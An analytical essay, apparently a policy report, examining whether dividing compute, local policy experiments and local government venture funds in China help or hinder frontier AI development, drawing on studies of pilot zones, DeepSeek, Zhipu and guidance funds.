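The delay grows with the number of sites. At the sixfold rate, dividing the chips between two sites causes a delay of less than five months, and dividing them among ten causes a delay of fifteen. A small team that is eleven months behind will stay behind until it finds something the large cluster's owner lacks or gets more chips, because the owner keeps improving its algorithms too.

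### Whether a small team can make the discovery

In the illustration, a team with 20,000 chips had the same chance of an advance as a team with 100,000. That overstates the small team's chances, because it can do fewer trial runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to *labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*. Under this formula, a team that keeps all its researchers but has a fifth of the compute would progress at 48 percent of its former speed.

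If the chance of an advance falls in the same proportion, each team has a 9.7 percent chance, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 40 percent. This assumes the country has enough good researchers to give every site a full team. If it also has to divide one team's people among the five sites, each has a 4 percent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent, slightly less than the single team had. Spreading out helps only if it brings in more talent or more varied ideas.

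Some evidence suggests that small efforts can still contribute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. But among innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year, so a site that is big enough today may soon be too small.

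A small team can also draw the wrong conclusion from a well-chosen experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little or even do harm in small training runs but become more valuable in large ones. In its invented example, a method saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A team with only enough compute for the smaller run might reasonably discard the method.

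The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is an example of an idea whose benefit grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which it was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which its inventors introduced it in 2017 gives an advantage of about 91 times. Researchers could have learned from even the smallest of these runs that the Transformer was a good idea, but not how good it was. An idea with a 5 percent benefit at small scale would be much easier to miss.

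This is the minimum size that Qian and colleagues' model lacks. It differs between ideas, and nobody knows it in advance. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale, and assumed that the gains don't. If the gains are larger in big runs, a team with a fifth of the compute is further behind than the table suggests.

### Training runs and research

Anthropic recently published evidence on how much the size of a training run matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which is a model's loss after it has learned from text but before further training by trial and error (reinforcement learning). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the article in detail.

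Kaplan writes that rapid algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, the 20,000 chips at each of the five sites would need just under five months for 10^26 operations. All 100,000 chips together would need one month. Each site could therefore have trained most of this year's Claude models, if its staff had the expertise.

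Learning how to train a model cheaply costs more than the training itself. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning. The algorithms that make Anthropic's training runs cheap came out of that research, so their success doesn't show that a team with little compute could have found them.

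Kaplan's figures also show that the 8 percent increase in loss is a poor guide to the final model's capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning. A small site with a good reinforcement learning method could overtake a large one with a better pretrained model, if it had enough compute left to use the method.

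Research experiments are easier to spread across data centres than a large training run. Hundreds of small experiments don't need to exchange results every few seconds, and in reinforcement learning, copies of a model can attempt problems at different sites. Splitting chips among five data centres is therefore much less of a handicap if one developer controls all five than if five developers have one each. With five developers, nobody can use all the chips when a promising experiment needs them.

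### Published methods and released models

Now suppose that all five teams publish their discoveries instead of keeping them to themselves, and that their advances are different enough to combine. Together they make one advance on average, compared with 0.2 for the single team, and everyone can use it. Splitting the chips is then worthwhile if the advance cuts the compute requirement by a factor of at least about 7.5, rather than 30.

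Publication also allows a better arrangement, in which the country gives five research teams 2,000 chips each and keeps the other 90,000 together for the developer that trains the final model. If 2,000 chips are enough to make the discoveries, the chance of an advance is still 67 percent, and the final run loses only a tenth of its compute, or about three weeks of progress at the sixfold rate. If each team needs 20,000 chips, none are left for the final run.

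China's leading developers learn from one another's published designs. In the summer of 2025, Moonshot gave its Kimi K2 model a design very similar to the one in DeepSeek's V3 report, so its researchers in Beijing didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's work in Hangzhou. When Hangzhou pays a company to release its model openly, as it now offers to do, much of the benefit goes to other cities.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets other teams run the model or train it further without paying for the original training run. In January 2025, for instance, DeepSeek built several small reasoning models on top of Alibaba's Qwen models. If one of the five sites released its weights, the other four could skip their own pretraining and use their chips for experiments. But the country's best starting model would still be one trained on 20,000 chips, and the other sites couldn't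 learn its training data or methods from the weights alone.

Neither kind of openness prevents all duplication. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so five teams may each spend months on the same dead end. A single developer can tell its other teams to stop once one team has failed. Companies may also publish late or leave out the details that matter most for competition.

Openness does less for China's position relative to other countries, since American developers can read Chinese papers too and don't always share their own work in return. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

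## What local experimentation has contributed

Local governments experiment with policies, such as a new subsidy or a looser permit rule. These can help frontier AI only by helping the companies that experiment with ways of training models. China has tried out policies locally for decades, so there is good evidence on how much can be learned from such trials.

### From a local trial to a national policy

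A ministry usually publishes guidelines for a policy it is considering, then assigns some localities to try it or invites volunteers. Each locality writes its own plan. If the ministry likes the results, it presents a few sites as models and extends the policy in rounds until it covers the country. Officials call this moving "from point to surface". In two 2008 articles, the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called it "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials can improvise, but leaders in Beijing decide what spreads. Heilmann thought the experiments depended on those leaders, who protected the officials running them and picked out the lessons that would apply elsewhere.

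Under Xi Jinping, a central document often comes before local policies. Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* describes how such a document permits localities to write similar policies and then report back. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 followed this order.

About 80 percent of new policy ideas from 2004 to 2020 first appeared at the local level, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), which traced 115,679 policy terms through 3.7 million documents. Roughly two-thirds of those ideas reached several other prefectures within three years, and nearly a quarter eventually became national pilots or directives.

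Rivalry seems to encourage local officials to invent policies but discourage them from copying their closest rivals. Luo and colleagues found that cities were less likely to learn from each other when their leaders were close competitors, with similar ages, education and careers, presumably because an official gets little credit for a rival's idea. Supporters of local rivalry expect the opposite, that competition will spread good policies. Adoption of a policy also fell by about 40 percent as soon as the politician who had created it left office, so that politician's lobbying must have accounted for a good part of its earlier spread.

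Officials also gain less from innovating than they once did. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about an 8 percent better chance of promotion. After that the advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar one. Local governments became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word. Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies set by the centre fit local industry 18 to 22 percent less well, and that the mismatch reduced output by about 400 billion yuan. One example is wind farms in provinces with little wind. Nearly all of China's AI policy dates from this more centralised period.

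### Why trials look better than they are

In Qian and colleagues' model of the M-form, a trial in one region shows for certain whether a policy is good. Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) examines how close real trials come to that, using 633 experiments that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020. About 46 percent never became national policy, so the trials screened out many proposals, although ministries seldom announced failures.

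Under the national planning commission's own principles, trial sites should be fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7 percent of the experiments they were richer on average than the places that didn't take part. The bias was slightly larger for simple policies, which suggests that it didn't arise mainly because complicated policies need capable governments to test them. It was also larger where local governments could volunteer than where the central government assigned the sites. Officials with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and a province received 28.8 percent more of them from a ministry when the minister had once worked there.

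Local officials tried harder during policy experiments than they normally would have. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant field by about 5 percent, and Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when the policy went national. Officials who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no comparable gain.

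The central government doesn't fully account for all this, though in principle it could. Wang and Yang looked at counties that earned unexpected money from land sales during a policy trial because of terrain and interest rates. If a county's land revenue doubled, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality.

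As a result, the average effect on economic growth shrank by 74 percent once a policy spread beyond its trial sites. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in the trial would, on average, add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. For example, one reform put counties directly under their provinces to give them more control of their finances. The early sites were rich counties, which gained from it, but poorer counties did worse. The central government stopped short of a national rollout, which Wang and Yang project would have had no net effect.

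Wang and Yang don't estimate whether China would have done better without policy trials, and it probably wouldn't have. The problems they found also matter less for frontier AI than for areas such as crop insurance, because a policy that works only in rich cities with strong universities is still useful if the leading developers are in those cities. Most of the waste would come when a ministry recommends the same policy to the rest of the country.

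### The AI pilot zones

China's Ministry of Science and Technology began formal AI trials with its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019). The guidelines invited cities to test AI in fields from farming to elderly care, try out policies on data, tax and recruitment, and study how AI affects jobs and incomes. Each pilot zone had to report every year and propose measures that other places could adopt. The ministry would then write up the best of these as examples for the country.

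These zones are not representative, because an applicant needed a core AI industry worth more than five billion yuan, related industries worth more than 20 billion, a university with an AI institute, and an existing AI plan and special fund. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* records that the ministry named seven zones in 2019. There were 18 by the end of 2021. The first seven included Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, the home cities of all eight leading developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were large companies by then, so the overlap mostly shows that the ministry chose cities that were already strong.

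*Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of a parallel scheme with a similar name, the "pilot zones for the innovative application of AI". Using data on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023, it compares changes in an index of the value of each city's patents between cities with and without a zone. Only nine cities had one. The main estimate is that a zone raised the index by about 2.2 standard deviations, but a method better suited to policies that start in different years gives 0.75.

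Even the lower figure is doubtful. The nine cities are large, and in each one the index was growing by at least 15 percent a year before its zone opened. If the index grows at that rate in both a large city and a small one, the gap between them in index points widens even without any policy. Han and colleagues report that the two groups were on similar trends before the zones began. But by 2023 the index was growing more slowly in eight of the nine cities than in any year before their zones, which they attribute to the pandemic. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier models, since a company can file hundreds on face recognition without training a language model.

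Li and Sun (2026), in *Future Industrial Policy and Artificial Intelligence Development*, studied local plans for "future industries" between 2009 and 2023. They found that the plans increased AI development, with a stronger effect in cities where AI had been weak. This is moderately encouraging for cities trying to catch up, but it provides little evidence about the few cities where developers are training frontier models.

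### Local AI laws

Shenzhen and Shanghai, evidently watching each other, both passed regulations to promote AI in 2022. Shenzhen's legislature passed its regulation first, on 30 August. Shanghai's followed on 22 September but took effect a month before Shenzhen's. American Affairs nevertheless credits Shanghai with the country's first AI law and with setting the template for other cities.

Both laws mainly encourage the industry. Shenzhen's lets companies try out low-risk products for which China has no standard yet, provided the products meet advanced international standards. Shanghai's lets regulators draw up a list of minor offences that they will not punish. The laws fit a wider pattern. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how local governments steer AI companies with subsidies, grants and tax breaks and leave most of the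 restrictions to others.

The timing of these local laws limited what they could contribute. They were written with robots, medical devices and cameras in mind, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within nine months of that release, China's internet regulator and six other central bodies had brought national rules for generative AI into force, and companies that wanted to launch a chatbot had to satisfy those rules.

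Wu (2025) sees more fragmentation than this, arguing in *Techno-Federalism* that AI regulation in China and the United States is partly converging on a patchwork in which technology companies act as a third regulator beside central and local governments. Companies can exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to get rules they like. That is plausible for driverless cars, which need a city's permission to use its roads, but it applies less to general-purpose models. Provincial offices receive a developer's application to launch one, but they apply national requirements, so Moonshot would gain little by moving from Beijing to Chengdu for a softer regulator. Fragmented regulation is therefore a smaller problem for China's frontier developers than fragmented computing power could be, and also a smaller source of useful experiments.

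### DeepSeek and Hangzhou

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and other cities wanted to imitate Hangzhou, where the company is based. Chinese media grouped DeepSeek with five other local start-ups as the "six little dragons". *Inside DeepSeek and the Other Little Dragons Transforming Hangzhou* attributes the city's rise largely to tax breaks and subsidies, a steady supply of skilled people, public-private cooperation, and spending on computing and other infrastructure.

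That may be a fair description of Hangzhou, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek's history very well. Liang Wenfeng grew up in Guangdong and studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. After graduating, he tried out uses for AI in Chengdu before turning to finance. In 2015, back in Hangzhou, he and his partners set up High-Flyer, which traded shares using computer models. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan and had spent about 1.2 billion on two computing clusters for its own research, the second with some 10,000 Nvidia chips. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and machines and some of its engineers. That year he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that venture investors had been hesitant because they wanted a product to sell soon and he wanted to put research first.

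City officials might well have hesitated for the same reason. Hangzhou's earlier AI support went largely to companies connected to Alibaba. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, examined the published budget of Hangzhou AI Town, a government-backed technology park. An Alibaba subsidiary's project had the most money for both research and office costs, and Alibaba's cloud business was a supplier for 25 of the 27 projects that received cloud services. The park was not set up to support a trading firm with an interest in language models.

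Hangzhou's more generous offers to model developers came late for DeepSeek. By July 2024, when the city's one-million-yuan prize for openly released models was in the news, DeepSeek had been releasing its models openly for eight months.

Hangzhou did offer DeepSeek a pleasant location and a large pool of software engineers, many of whom Alibaba had trained or attracted. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, although it answers to the education ministry in Beijing. Hangzhou's officials also left High-Flyer alone to make money and spend it on a project with no obvious commercial purpose. Under the theory of market-preserving federalism, competition would explain this restraint, since a city that interfered might have lost the firm to Shanghai. It is just as likely that the officials hadn't noticed what the firm was doing. National regulators posed a more serious threat to DeepSeek's funding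 when they tightened the rules for computer-driven trading in 2024, and city officials could not have protected it from them.

Little evidence suggests that local rivalry created DeepSeek. Liang does not appear to have chosen among competing offers from cities, and his money came from the stock market. The claim that rivalry helped the company grow before 2025 rests only on amenities open to any technology firm in Hangzhou. Good evidence suggests that local government left the company alone, but rivalry may not have been the reason, and many cities that also left their trading firms alone produced no frontier model.

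The case for rivalry is better for the video game company Game Science, another of the six dragons. It began in Shenzhen and moved much of its team to Hangzhou in 2018, partly because living there was cheaper and quieter.

### Zhipu and Beijing

Public bodies contributed much more to Zhipu. Its founders came from a research group at Tsinghua University that had been building tools to search and map scientific literature since 2006, and they turned that work into a company in 2019. They did not yet have a large language model. The resources to train one came partly from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the city government and the science ministry had helped set up in November 2018.

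In 2020 the academy began WuDao, a project to train very large models, and put Tang Jie, the leader of the Tsinghua group, in charge. More than a hundred researchers from several universities and institutes joined and gained experience of large training runs two years before ChatGPT, when few Chinese investors would have paid for such runs. Researchers at Tsinghua, the academy and elsewhere wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the design behind Zhipu's first language models. Yang Zhilin, a co-author, later founded Moonshot. One institute with local backing thus contributed to two of the eight leading developers.

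Nesta's *Hybridised industrial ecosystems* credits Beijing's AI pilot zone with creating a supportive environment for institutes such as the academy. The zone dates from February 2019, three months after the academy opened, so it can't have led to the academy's founding. It is also unclear whether Beijing was reacting to other cities. The science ministry was a partner, the State Council had called for a national effort in 2017, and the capital already had the country's largest concentration of AI researchers. Tsinghua, like Zhejiang University, belongs to the education ministry. Zhipu's origins support the case for public research funding more than the case for competition among places.

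Competition is easier to see in Zhipu's later growth. In March 2025, within weeks of R1's success, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the company. Hangzhou already had DeepSeek and Alibaba, so its investment in a Beijing developer is hard to explain except as an attempt to attract some of Zhipu's business and staff. Zhipu was burning through cash and needed the money. It had already been training large models for several years, so competition between cities helped sustain the company but did not create it. Cheng and Lim find that the state usually takes a minority stake in AI companies and leaves daily management to the founders, which makes such investment less intrusive.

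### What other cities copied

Officials and journalists elsewhere in China responded to DeepSeek with some embarrassment. In February 2025 the newspaper of Jiangsu's Party committee ran commentaries on why Hangzhou had produced DeepSeek while Nanjing, Jiangsu's capital, had produced nothing similar. The question was reasonable, because Nanjing has many more leading universities than Hangzhou.

One popular answer was that Hangzhou's officials respond to every request and otherwise don't disturb companies. This is good advice, but it gave other cities only a slogan to copy, and Shanghai's leaders had been using almost the same words since about 2018. It is also hard to follow, because an official who leaves a company alone has nothing to report to superiors, and Luo and colleagues found evidence that superiors have come to reward visible compliance. No city can copy what mattered most, a wealthy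 founder willing to spend his own fortune on research.

Local governments copied one another more quickly in using DeepSeek's models. Because anyone could download R1, a city needed only some chips and a contractor to run it. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's technology to handle tasks such as drafting documents and sorting residents' requests. Many other places announced similar systems within weeks. Some of these systems were probably for show. Overall, they spread a useful technology and gave officials practice with it, but did not help anyone train a better model.

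Computing vouchers are the clearest case of an AI policy that went from a local trial to national use. Chengdu proposed them in January 2023, the national planning commission recommended them that December, and other cities and provinces followed. Unlike the slogan, a voucher is a specific policy that another city can adopt in a few months and adjust to its own budget. Most of the copying came after the central document, which fits the pattern Tsai and Lin describe. No published study seems to compare similar companies with and without vouchers, so local governments have copied the policy based on Beijing's recommendation and one another's example, without much evidence of whether it leads to better models.

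## Local investment: which firms it finds and which it keeps alive

A city that buys shares in an AI company, rather than giving it vouchers toward its bills, becomes a part-owner and can lose its investment. State investors now dominate Chinese venture capital. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that they supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports that state-backed managers made up just over a third of equity fund managers in the first half of 2026 but managed 71 percent of the capital. These figures include national funds and state-owned companies as well as local governments.

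Local government investment helps frontier AI if it finds good companies that private investors overlook, but does harm if local governments then keep weak companies going with money, chips and engineers that stronger ones could use.

### How a government venture fund works

A government venture fund starts with public money, usually from taxes or land sales. State companies, state banks and private investors add to it, and a manager decides which companies to buy into. The fund makes a profit if it later sells its shares for more than it paid, either on a stock exchange after the company lists or to another investor.

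Under national rules, fund managers should choose companies on commercial grounds. But Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* cites a survey in which 29 percent of funds gave government bodies the final say on investments and 25 percent put them on the investment committee. Officials want jobs, tax revenue and new buildings as well as a return. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a survey of local state investors, a banker said that their accounting was stricter than that of commercial funds and that many decisions went up to the local Party secretary's level.

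Many funds must also invest locally. The manager typically promises to bring the city local investment worth a multiple of its contribution. If the city puts in 100 million yuan and the multiple is 1.5, the manager has to arrange 150 million yuan of local investment. A company from elsewhere can often count towards the total by opening a subsidiary in the city.

Such duties can spread a company's operations across many places. Dreame, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners based in Suzhou, planned an industrial fund of 20 billion yuan and had received 7 billion by June 2026. Caixin reported that it had met local investment duties in 17 places. A model developer could tolerate having to open 17 sales offices, but spreading its chips across 17 small computing centres would be a serious waste.

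### Which AI companies the funds find

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of these funds. It combines two commercial databases with China's company register, covering 2000 to mid-2023. Because funds often invest in other funds, the study traces the money through up to four layers, linking more than 90 percent of it to operating companies.

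The paper identifies 1,863 government funds with $912 billion between them, but it describes this figure both as the funds' total capital and as the amount they invested, so actual investment may have been lower. About $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies, an average of $19 million each. AI made up 23 percent of the government funds' investment and 21 percent of private funds', so officials favored AI about as much as private investors did.

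Government money was spread much more evenly across the country than private money. Private funds had their headquarters mostly in rich coastal provinces and were almost absent from many poorer ones. Government funds were distributed roughly in line with AI companies, with any excess in poorer provinces. Beraja and colleagues argue that this corrects a failure in private investment, because some founders can't easily move to the cities where private investors look for companies.

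Government funds also chose companies that had produced less AI software. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies then increased their output by about 500 percent by the end of 2023, growing faster than the privately backed ones but still producing less in total. Their faster growth is partly due to their low starting point. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products.

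Local knowledge seems to help. Companies backed by a fund from their own area had about the same record at the start as those backed from outside, but produced more software afterwards. Beraja and colleagues suggest that local funds can recognise promise that doesn't show up in the data. A local government can also become a customer of the company it has invested in, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that government contracts stimulate AI companies' innovation. But private funds show the same local advantage, perhaps more strongly, so contracts probably aren't the whole explanation.

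Of the 4,115 AI companies with both government and private backing, 71 percent received government money first. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the difference was largest for companies with weak records. This suggests that private investors treated the government's choice of a company as useful information. But only about a fifth of the government funds' AI investments were direct, so most gave private investors little of this information.

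The order of investment doesn't prove that government money attracted private money. Officials may have reached companies that private investors would have found a year later. Private investors may also have expected the government to protect a company it partly owned. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

### From AI companies to frontier developers

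The study's definition of an AI company is very broad and could easily include a maker of factory equipment. Beraja and colleagues searched registration records for terms such as machine learning, big data, robotics and automation, and found 1.4 million companies. The AI investment reached fewer than 1 percent of them, although Stanford SCCEI's summary of the paper, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, describes it as going to all 1.4 million.

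Counting software products is an equally poor guide to frontier capability. Ten programs for inspecting car parts outweigh a single language model, however good the model is. The data also end in 2023, when several of today's leading developers were just starting.

The funds' clearest advantage over private investors is that they invest across a wider area, but this matters least in frontier AI. The eight leading developers are all in four cities where private investors were already looking. A gifted founder may well come from a poor province, but will probably have studied in one of the big cities and can start a company there. The funds' willingness to back companies with little to show could matter more, since a new research laboratory has no products.

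*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* casts doubt on that willingness. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) examined 415,662 venture investments, of which 107,109 involved government money, and found that government funds prefer older companies with more capital. A fund with these preferences would probably have passed over DeepSeek in 2023. The finding can still be consistent with that of Beraja and colleagues, because an old, well-funded company may have produced little AI software, as with a machinery company that has recently moved into automation.

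### Many funds, fewer investments

Wei and colleagues found a wide gap between what local governments announced and what they did. By 2021 China had 1,849 government funds that together aimed to raise 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). Only 26 percent had reached their targets, and only 34 percent had made even one investment. The 34 percent figure may be too low, because the commercial database used in the study probably lacked some investments, especially those made through several layers of funds.

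Their interviews with five people in Beijing help explain the gap. Local governments expected private partners to contribute two or three times as much as the fund did, and to accept restrictions on where they invested. Successful investment firms could raise money without such conditions, so the partners tended to be weaker firms that had trouble raising the rest. Governments in the richest coastal provinces could supply up to 70 percent of a fund's target, but some northern governments supplied at most 10 percent.

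A field experiment supports the interviewees' account. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) asked Chinese fund managers to rate invented profiles of possible investors, promising to introduce them to real investors like the ones they rated highly. On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference. The best-performing managers disliked these investors most. A city may therefore have to choose among managers who can't attract other investors.

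Even with good partners, a fund needs companies to invest in. One investor told Wei and colleagues that almost every province had set up a biomedical fund, although only a few cities had strong biomedical companies. Local leaders also move on after a few years, and their successors prefer to start their own funds. Funds that never invest take nothing from frontier developers, so the number of funds overstates the fragmentation. Even Shenzhen, one of the richest cities, ended its involvement in 19 inactive funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion yuan.

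### Shares in place of subsidies

Government funds spread partly because the central government made subsidies harder to give. In 2014 it amended the Budget Law to restrict local borrowing and spending outside the budget, then ordered localities later that year to stop setting their own subsidy rates. Cheng and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. Cities that had given generous subsidies had more to cut, so if the law pushed governments into venture capital, those cities should have moved into it the most.

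A city whose earlier subsidies were 10 percent higher relative to its economy made about 3.8 percent more government venture investments after the change than it would otherwise have made. Private investments rose by about 3.5 percent. The number of new companies fell by around 0.8 percent, but those that did start had more capital, and the city's patents were cited more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that funds are more selective than subsidies and discourage weak companies from starting.

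That conclusion is plausible, but the cities cut subsidies and expanded their funds at the same time. Fewer companies would have started after the subsidy cuts even if nobody had set up a fund. Starting capital is also a crude measure of quality. A separate increase in patents granted disappeared once the researchers allowed for each province's existing trend.

KrASIA, citing the economist Lan Xiaohuan, gives a less flattering explanation for the same boom. Under the amended law, higher levels of government could reclaim money that a local government had left unspent for two years. Officials therefore needed to spend it quickly, and putting it in a fund counted as spending. This would help explain why so many of the funds in Wei and colleagues' data had made no investments.

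Either way, the change probably helped frontier AI a little, because a city that buys shares has to pick companies and may lose money on them, whereas a general subsidy rewards any company that qualifies. But the benefit depends on private investors sharing the risk, and they are becoming scarcer. Yue reports that in the first half of 2026, as regulators tightened the rules for private funds, 18 fund managers left the official register for every one that joined.

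### Local stakes in the leading developers

Zhipu has taken money from more cities than any other leading developer is known to have. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) lists five places whose state investors committed money to Zhipu within about four months.

| Place | State investors | Date in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | A city investment group and a Shangcheng district company | March | Over 1 billion yuan, possibly with others |
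| Zhuhai | Huafa Group | March | 500 million yuan |
| Chengdu | High-Tech Zone | March | 300 million yuan |
| Beijing | City AI industry fund | April | 200 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | July | 1 billion yuan, in stages |

These commitments add up to about 3 billion yuan, or a little less if other investors supplied part of the March round. A report on Zhipu's prospectus, carried by the brokerage Webull, puts the company's total fundraising before its stock market listing at more than 8.3 billion yuan. By that figure, local governments supplied up to about a third of the total in 2025 alone. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, gives a total of more than 16 billion yuan, which would reduce the share to less than a fifth, but the prospectus is the better authority.

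Zhipu's research spending rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2024, and reached 1.6 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *IPO News* (2025). At the 2025 rate, 3 billion yuan would pay for about eleven months of research.

The cities wanted something in return for their investment. Chengdu hoped to create Sichuan's first major AI model, and Shanghai's investors agreed to build AI infrastructure in the city with Zhipu and two other local partners, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. These projects could take up some of Zhipu's staff time, but they don't require it to move its main research team. Zhipu could meet Chengdu's wish with fairly little work by adapting a model it already had.

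No city controls Zhipu. When it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, its chairman, Liu Debing, was the largest shareholder, with 20.8 percent, according to etnet's *Company Information*. Beijing's Haidian district, where Zhipu grew, invested in it through a district-owned company that also backed ModelBest, a developer of small language models. KrASIA reports that Haidian promised 9.9 billion of the 10 billion yuan in the investment company's newest fund, which shows how little private money some of these funds contain.

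Stock markets soon provided Zhipu with more money than the cities had. Its Hong Kong listing raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($552 million), compared with about $420 million from the five places, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced plans in June 2026 to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. Local investment may still have been decisive in early 2025, when Zhipu was losing money and had not yet listed.

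StepFun has also relied on local governments. State funds from Shanghai and two of its districts and investors from Wuxi and Xiamen joined a round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026. In May the company raised almost $2.5 billion more, mostly from electronics companies such as Huaqin and ZTE, though an investment company owned by Hong Kong's government also took part. ifeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) puts the total for the two rounds at more than 20 billion yuan. Local money was therefore important early in the year but a fairly small share of the total by midyear.

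Private money matters more at the other leading developers. Alibaba disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for about 36 percent of Moonshot, nearly twice the five places' combined commitments to Zhipu in 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund their models from the profits of their other businesses. Chen names DeepSeek among the technology companies with state investors, but DeepSeek made its reputation with High-Flyer's money, so any later state investment can't explain its early success.

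Local funds have therefore helped sustain at least two of the eight leading developers, but there is little sign that they found any that private investors had missed. Zhipu, for instance, received money from the five places only after DeepSeek's success.

### Why a city rescues a failing company

A local government that owns part of a failing company has several reasons to put in more money. The company employs people, pays taxes and buys from local suppliers. If it closes, the official who approved the investment may have to answer for a loss of state assets. Investing more can postpone that loss until someone else is in charge.

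Suppose a rescue costs a city 100 million yuan and preserves 130 million yuan in wages, taxes and other local benefits. The rescued company then takes 80 million yuan of profit from stronger competitors in other cities. The city gains 30 million yuan, but the country loses 50 million. Mayors have no reason to count the losses of companies elsewhere. If every city does this, too many companies share the market, and the best ones have less profit to spend on research.

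Some state funds are less forgiving and have gone to court to make a company or its founder buy back the fund's shares. Investment contracts in China often require such a buyback if the company fails to go public by a set date. The fear of losing state assets can therefore hasten a company's failure as well as delay it. Cheng and colleagues found that the shift from subsidies to government funds made no clear difference to how many companies closed.

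### Ships and cars

Shipbuilding is the best-measured case of Chinese industrial policy leaving too many producers. In the 2000s the central government set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder, and coastal localities helped new shipyards with cheap land and quick licences. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, in *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025), built an economic model of the world's shipyards to estimate what would have happened without this support. They could not observe most subsidies, so they inferred them from changes in shipyards' costs and decisions that other factors did not explain.

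One study estimates that from 2006 to 2013 China's subsidies for shipbuilding raised investment in the industry by about 140 percent and more than doubled the rate at which new shipyards opened. China's share of the world market rose by over 40 percent. But most of the gain was business taken from foreign shipyards, and the additional profits of Chinese shipyards were worth only 18 percent of the subsidies. Subsidies for new entrants were the least effective, because they attracted small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand fell. The policy would have been much more effective if it had supported the most productive yards.

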